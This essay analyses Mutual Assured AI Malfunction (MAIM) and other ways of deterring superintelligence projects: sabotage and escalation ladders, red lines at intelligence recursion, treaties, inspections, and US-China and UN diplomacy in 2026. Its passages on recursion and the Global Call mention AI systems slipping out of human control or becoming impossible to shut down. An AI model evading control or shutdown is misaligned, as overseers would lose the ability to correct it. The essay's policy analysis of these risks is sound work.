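The best-known plan for such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under this plan, if one state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because each state expects this, none makes the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which any nuclear attack would have brought equally devastating retaliation.

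The argument is that a state that alone possessed AI scientists better than any human could design new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Those rivals would not be satisfied by any promise to use this power peacefully, so they would risk a confrontation rather than let the project finish. They could also disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

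Wildeford and Delaney explain how a threat should lead to peace. If China threatens to attack, the United States can race on and risk war or accept slower AI development on both sides. Because a war would do so much harm, it should accept the slowdown.

MAIM seems to be both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that powerful states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects with or without a theory of deterrence. They recommend that states make this less dangerous by explaining in advance what they would respond to, and by not fortifying their own projects so heavily that they alarm rivals.

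The proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, or AI research done without people. A six-month lead may not matter much today, but if a recursion made research ten times faster, the leader would do five years' worth of today's research in that time. People would also supervise the AI systems very little, so the developer might lose control of the result. That risk gives even the developer's allies a reason to object.

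The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. According to MIRI, the ladder gives the target a chance to back down after each step and lets the deterrer find out whether milder measures work before it tries harsher ones.

### Sabotage that only delays

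MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice any interference and restore the last undamaged copy. Chips from different manufacturers, spread across many sites and operators, are hard to disable all at once, and staff could cut the power as soon as they saw something wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached.

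Abecassis has seen the same thing in tabletop exercises where participants play the governments of the United States and China. The two sides often sabotage each other in secret, and both keep progressing, but more slowly. He said his sample was limited, but he had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

Suppose the leading state is three years from superintelligence and its rival three and a half, and each loses three months of progress a year to sabotage. The leader now needs 48 months and the rival 56, so the leader still finishes first and its lead grows from six months to eight. Sabotage would have to slow the leader more than the rival to change who finishes first.

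Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a regime with proper verification, but they do not claim it can do so for good. They compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is more accurate than the one with MAD but not very encouraging, since the bombing in 2025 left inspectors unable to say where the enriched uranium was. A delay is worth much more if the two governments use it to negotiate than if both spend it moving their chips to safer places.

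### Whether stopping costs less than being stopped

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published a few days after *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

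The objection depends on what else an attack would destroy. Let W be the value of the forbidden project, V the value of everything else that an attack would take with it, and s the chance that an attack comes and succeeds. If the state stops, it keeps V. If it carries on, it can expect (1 − s) × (V + W). Leaving aside the cost of the attempt, the threat deters when

s > W / (V + W)

If the attack destroys only the project, V is zero and only a certain attack deters, as Rehman and colleagues say. The data centre in the earlier example brings a state 100 from ordinary uses and 20 from a dangerous project. If an attack would destroy the whole site, a 17 per cent chance of attack is enough to deter the state (20 / 120). If the project is worth 500 instead of 20, the chance has to exceed 83 per cent (500 / 600).

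Hendrycks and Khoja's reply applies to the case with the larger V. They want states to tie the threat to an especially risky method, such as a recursion, so that a rival can give up that method and keep the rest of its AI industry. They add that a rival that continues anyway must spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that it reveals its intentions if it continues despite both early sabotage and offers to negotiate.

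The reply works only if a recursion isn't worth vastly more than ordinary AI, but the case for MAIM depends on the claim that it is. MIRI makes this point about the gains from AI in general. If the winner can dominate the world, the prospect of a delay won't deter a determined state, so its rival has to threaten things unrelated to AI. That would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate.

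MIRI also argues, in MAIM's favour, that states tend to avoid risk. A government might turn down a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of losing an enormous investment, even if the prize were large enough to make the expected return positive. However, fear of what a rival will do with superintelligence could make the same government take risks it would normally refuse.

### Threatening a nuclear power

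The formula also shows why threats at the two ends of the ladder have opposite weaknesses. A threat to interfere covertly with a training run is credible, but the target would lose little besides the project. An attack that destroys whole data centres would do the target far more damage, but the target may doubt that anyone would carry it out.

Wildeford and Delaney think such threats might themselves be deterred. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might well accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war by disabling an American AI project. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its projects' progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without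 well-coordinated red lines.

They also list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM has them. They think four are missing: a clear line, a visible attack, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are the ability to retaliate after a first strike, the success of the retaliation and the difficulty of losing control of the weapon.

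Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of this list is irrelevant because under MAIM a state disrupts a project when it sees a threat, rather than retaliating after an attack. Sabotage can also deter even if nobody can tell who did it, because a developer that expects it still has a reason to hold back.

This is right about MAD but creates a problem for the escalation ladder. Anonymous sabotage is safer for the attacker, so the threat of it is easier to believe. But the early steps are also meant as a warning to the target that it has gone too far and that worse will follow, and a target that doesn't know who attacked it can't ask what would make the attacks stop. An attacker could send a private message through diplomats, but that would mean admitting responsibility.

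Another doubt is what other countries would think, since most people regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is seeking total dominance, and that opinion will change once security officials understand the danger, as it did with nuclear weapons.

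There was little sign of such a change in late 2026. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke openly of an AI race when he returned from a meeting with the Chinese leadership in November, and said "We must stay ahead". If the US government had considered the race itself an act of aggression, it would hardly have expected China to accept such a statement.

### A threat to obtain inspections

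Defenders of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to admit inspectors. MIRI calls this circular because the threat itself depends on inspections. The only solution MIRI sees is for a state to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI, until its rival agrees to inspections. MIRI considers this approach unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

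Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with espionage, but that breaks the circle only if spies can recognise a recursion. If they can't, a state could instead draw its first line at a refusal to allow inspections. A refusal is easy to observe but poor evidence of guilt. Saddam Hussein's government had obstructed inspectors, yet after the 2003 invasion the Americans found no stockpiles of the weapons they had accused it of hiding.

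### How long a recursion would take

A line at intelligence recursion is useful only if others have time to respond after a state crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections that a recursion would take months to years, but they attribute to Abecassis the view that it could be over in days to weeks. MIRI's essay says only that it might proceed too quickly for others to identify and respond to it.

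Suppose a government needs two months to notice a rival's recursion and another month to decide and prepare to sabotage it. If the recursion takes a year, sabotage can still matter for the remaining nine months, but a two-week recursion would be over before the government noticed it. The government can't know beforehand how long a recursion will take. If it thought a two-week recursion at all likely, it would have a reason to attack before anyone crossed the threshold, and staying below the threshold would then no longer protect its rival.

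The months-to-years estimate also starts when people drop out of the research, and AI may have sped up the work considerably by then. According to METR, progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed while people were still involved. A state with a similar speedup would be closer to superintelligence when it crossed the line, and its rivals would have less time.

MIRI therefore considers the line late even if the recursion is slow, and prefers a limit on chips or data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree, writing that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. The two sides differ mainly over whether states should start with the late line or the early one. An early line seems safer if governments will accept it, but they have less reason to do so while the danger looks distant.

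### Whether companies would feel the threat

MAIM is a theory about governments, but companies do most frontier AI development. A foreign threat can reach a company in two ways.

A threat from another state can deter a company by acting through the company's government. The United States has shown that it can stop a model quickly, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but it is unclear whether it would do so because of a Chinese threat. MIRI suggests that governments may let companies continue because they fear that any intervention would spoil their own chance of winning. President Trump's comments in November lend this some support. He said he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

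The threat can also affect the company directly, since the data centres a rival state would attack belong to the company or its suppliers. Insurance policies commonly exclude acts of war, so investors would bear much of the loss. The prospect of that loss might influence managers more than a threat to the national interest, especially if a small act of sabotage had shown the danger was real. But the company would probably ask its government for protection before it considered stopping. And if the rival threatened wider hostilities, most of the damage would fall on other people, so the company would give it too little weight.

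Companies also rent computing power abroad, as Chinese firms have done. A state that attacked a data centre outside China to stop a Chinese project would be attacking a third country. Its threat against China would then depend on whether it was willing to harm a government that had done nothing wrong.

### Limits that states agree on

States could negotiate a limit, including how to check compliance and respond to violations. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with signatories "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement ignored it. In 2025 MIRI researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track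 chips to verify the cap. They acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

Yudkowsky's moratorium needs force as much as MAIM does. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise argue that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. But under a treaty, the target has agreed to the limit, knows where it is, and has admitted inspectors, so it can't easily call a penalty an act of aggression. A country that never signed still can, and Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike was meant for such a country.

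A treaty also makes it easier to give a state something in return for restraint. MIRI suggests that deterrence could combine threats with a share in the benefits of AI. This share would add to V in the formula above, and a state would forfeit it by crossing the line. If the dangerous project is worth 500 and the state has other benefits worth 100 at stake, the chance of losing them has to exceed 83 per cent to deter it. If cooperation brings another 400, the chance needed falls to 50 per cent.

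In September 2026 Wagman proposed a more modest plan for the United States and China to agree on shared warning signs and on brakes to apply when those signs appeared. Neither side would have to give up anything until then, which should make the plan easier to sign than a moratorium. But Anthropic's promise to pause was also conditional, and Anthropic dropped it when its models were getting close to the threshold. Two governments would be tempted to do the same and would trust each other less, so the plan depends on the consequences for cheating that Wagman also asks for.

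Some researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Assurance, like the partial reassurance that Patell and Guest recommend, would be meant to keep a rival from going to war.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to deter conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Submarines are the usual example. Once each side had missiles at sea that would survive a surprise attack, neither gained much by striking first. In the earlier example of preventive war, state B accepted a loss of 30 from attacking to avoid a loss of 100. If resilience reduced that loss of 100 to 25, B would not attack the programme.

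Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Resilience makes second place more bearable, which reduces the pressure to race or attack, but it does nothing to stop either state from building a system it can't control. MAIM might stop that, but at a higher risk of war. The choice between them depends on whether war or loss of control is the greater danger.

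Export controls on chips could serve as a penalty short of violence. The United States could sell China advanced chips for as long as China kept to an agreed limit, and threaten to stop if it didn't. But the United States already restricts those chips regardless of what China does about safety, and on 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules on exports and on renting chips remotely. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was developing its own. Another restriction would hurt China less if it depended less on American chips.

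### The United Nations and the end-of-2026 deadline

In September 2025 a group of politicians, scientists and public figures presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly, asking governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 200 people had signed it, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as reported in Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії" для використання штучного інтелекту*.

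The Global Call suggested possible lines but left the definitions, and so the hardest decisions, to governments. Its examples included using AI to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that people can't shut down. It proposed that an agreement should contain a clear list of prohibitions, independent verification and an international body to oversee compliance, which would provide the monitoring and communication that deterrence needs.

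At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, about five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted it in place in 2027, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The UN had already created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The dialogue first met in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027 (dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*).

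The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed the closest thing to a penalty. He told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to enter a market. A large group of countries could impose that condition on American and Chinese companies without either government's consent.

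Trump had already ruled out American support for international control of AI, which he dismissed as a "globalist scheme" in his September speech to the UN General Assembly (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

International negotiations can be slow even on a narrower subject, such as autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a conference in Geneva agreed only to work out a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the talks take place under a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A red line for AI capabilities that needed everyone's approval would face the same obstacle. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures and would cover most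 of the leading developers.

### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement set the next exchange for "by November 2026" and used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement said "in November 2026" and used "AI".

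Neither statement mentioned a limit on what anyone may build. In a speech in early November, Bessent described exchanges about serious incidents and how to test models before release, but he described no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). As of 17 November, the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

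Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions autonomously and that people should always be involved in military decisions. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The agreement goes further than one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

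The Shenzhen agreement limits what the two armed forces do with AI. It would not stop either country from starting an intelligence recursion in a civilian laboratory. Bessent announced no inspections or penalties, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered an attack or merely approved a computer's suggestion. When Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November, he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, he must expect an enormous gain from crossing a line, and a rival would need a correspondingly large threat to deter him.

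The incident channel is closer to a threshold, because the governments would have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what might qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

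A low threshold for reporting would tell each side more about the other's projects but also expose more of each side's own failures. Triolo added that both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report incidents to them. The channel could still prevent a mistaken response, because a government that learned of an accident from its rival might be less likely to treat it as an attack. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.
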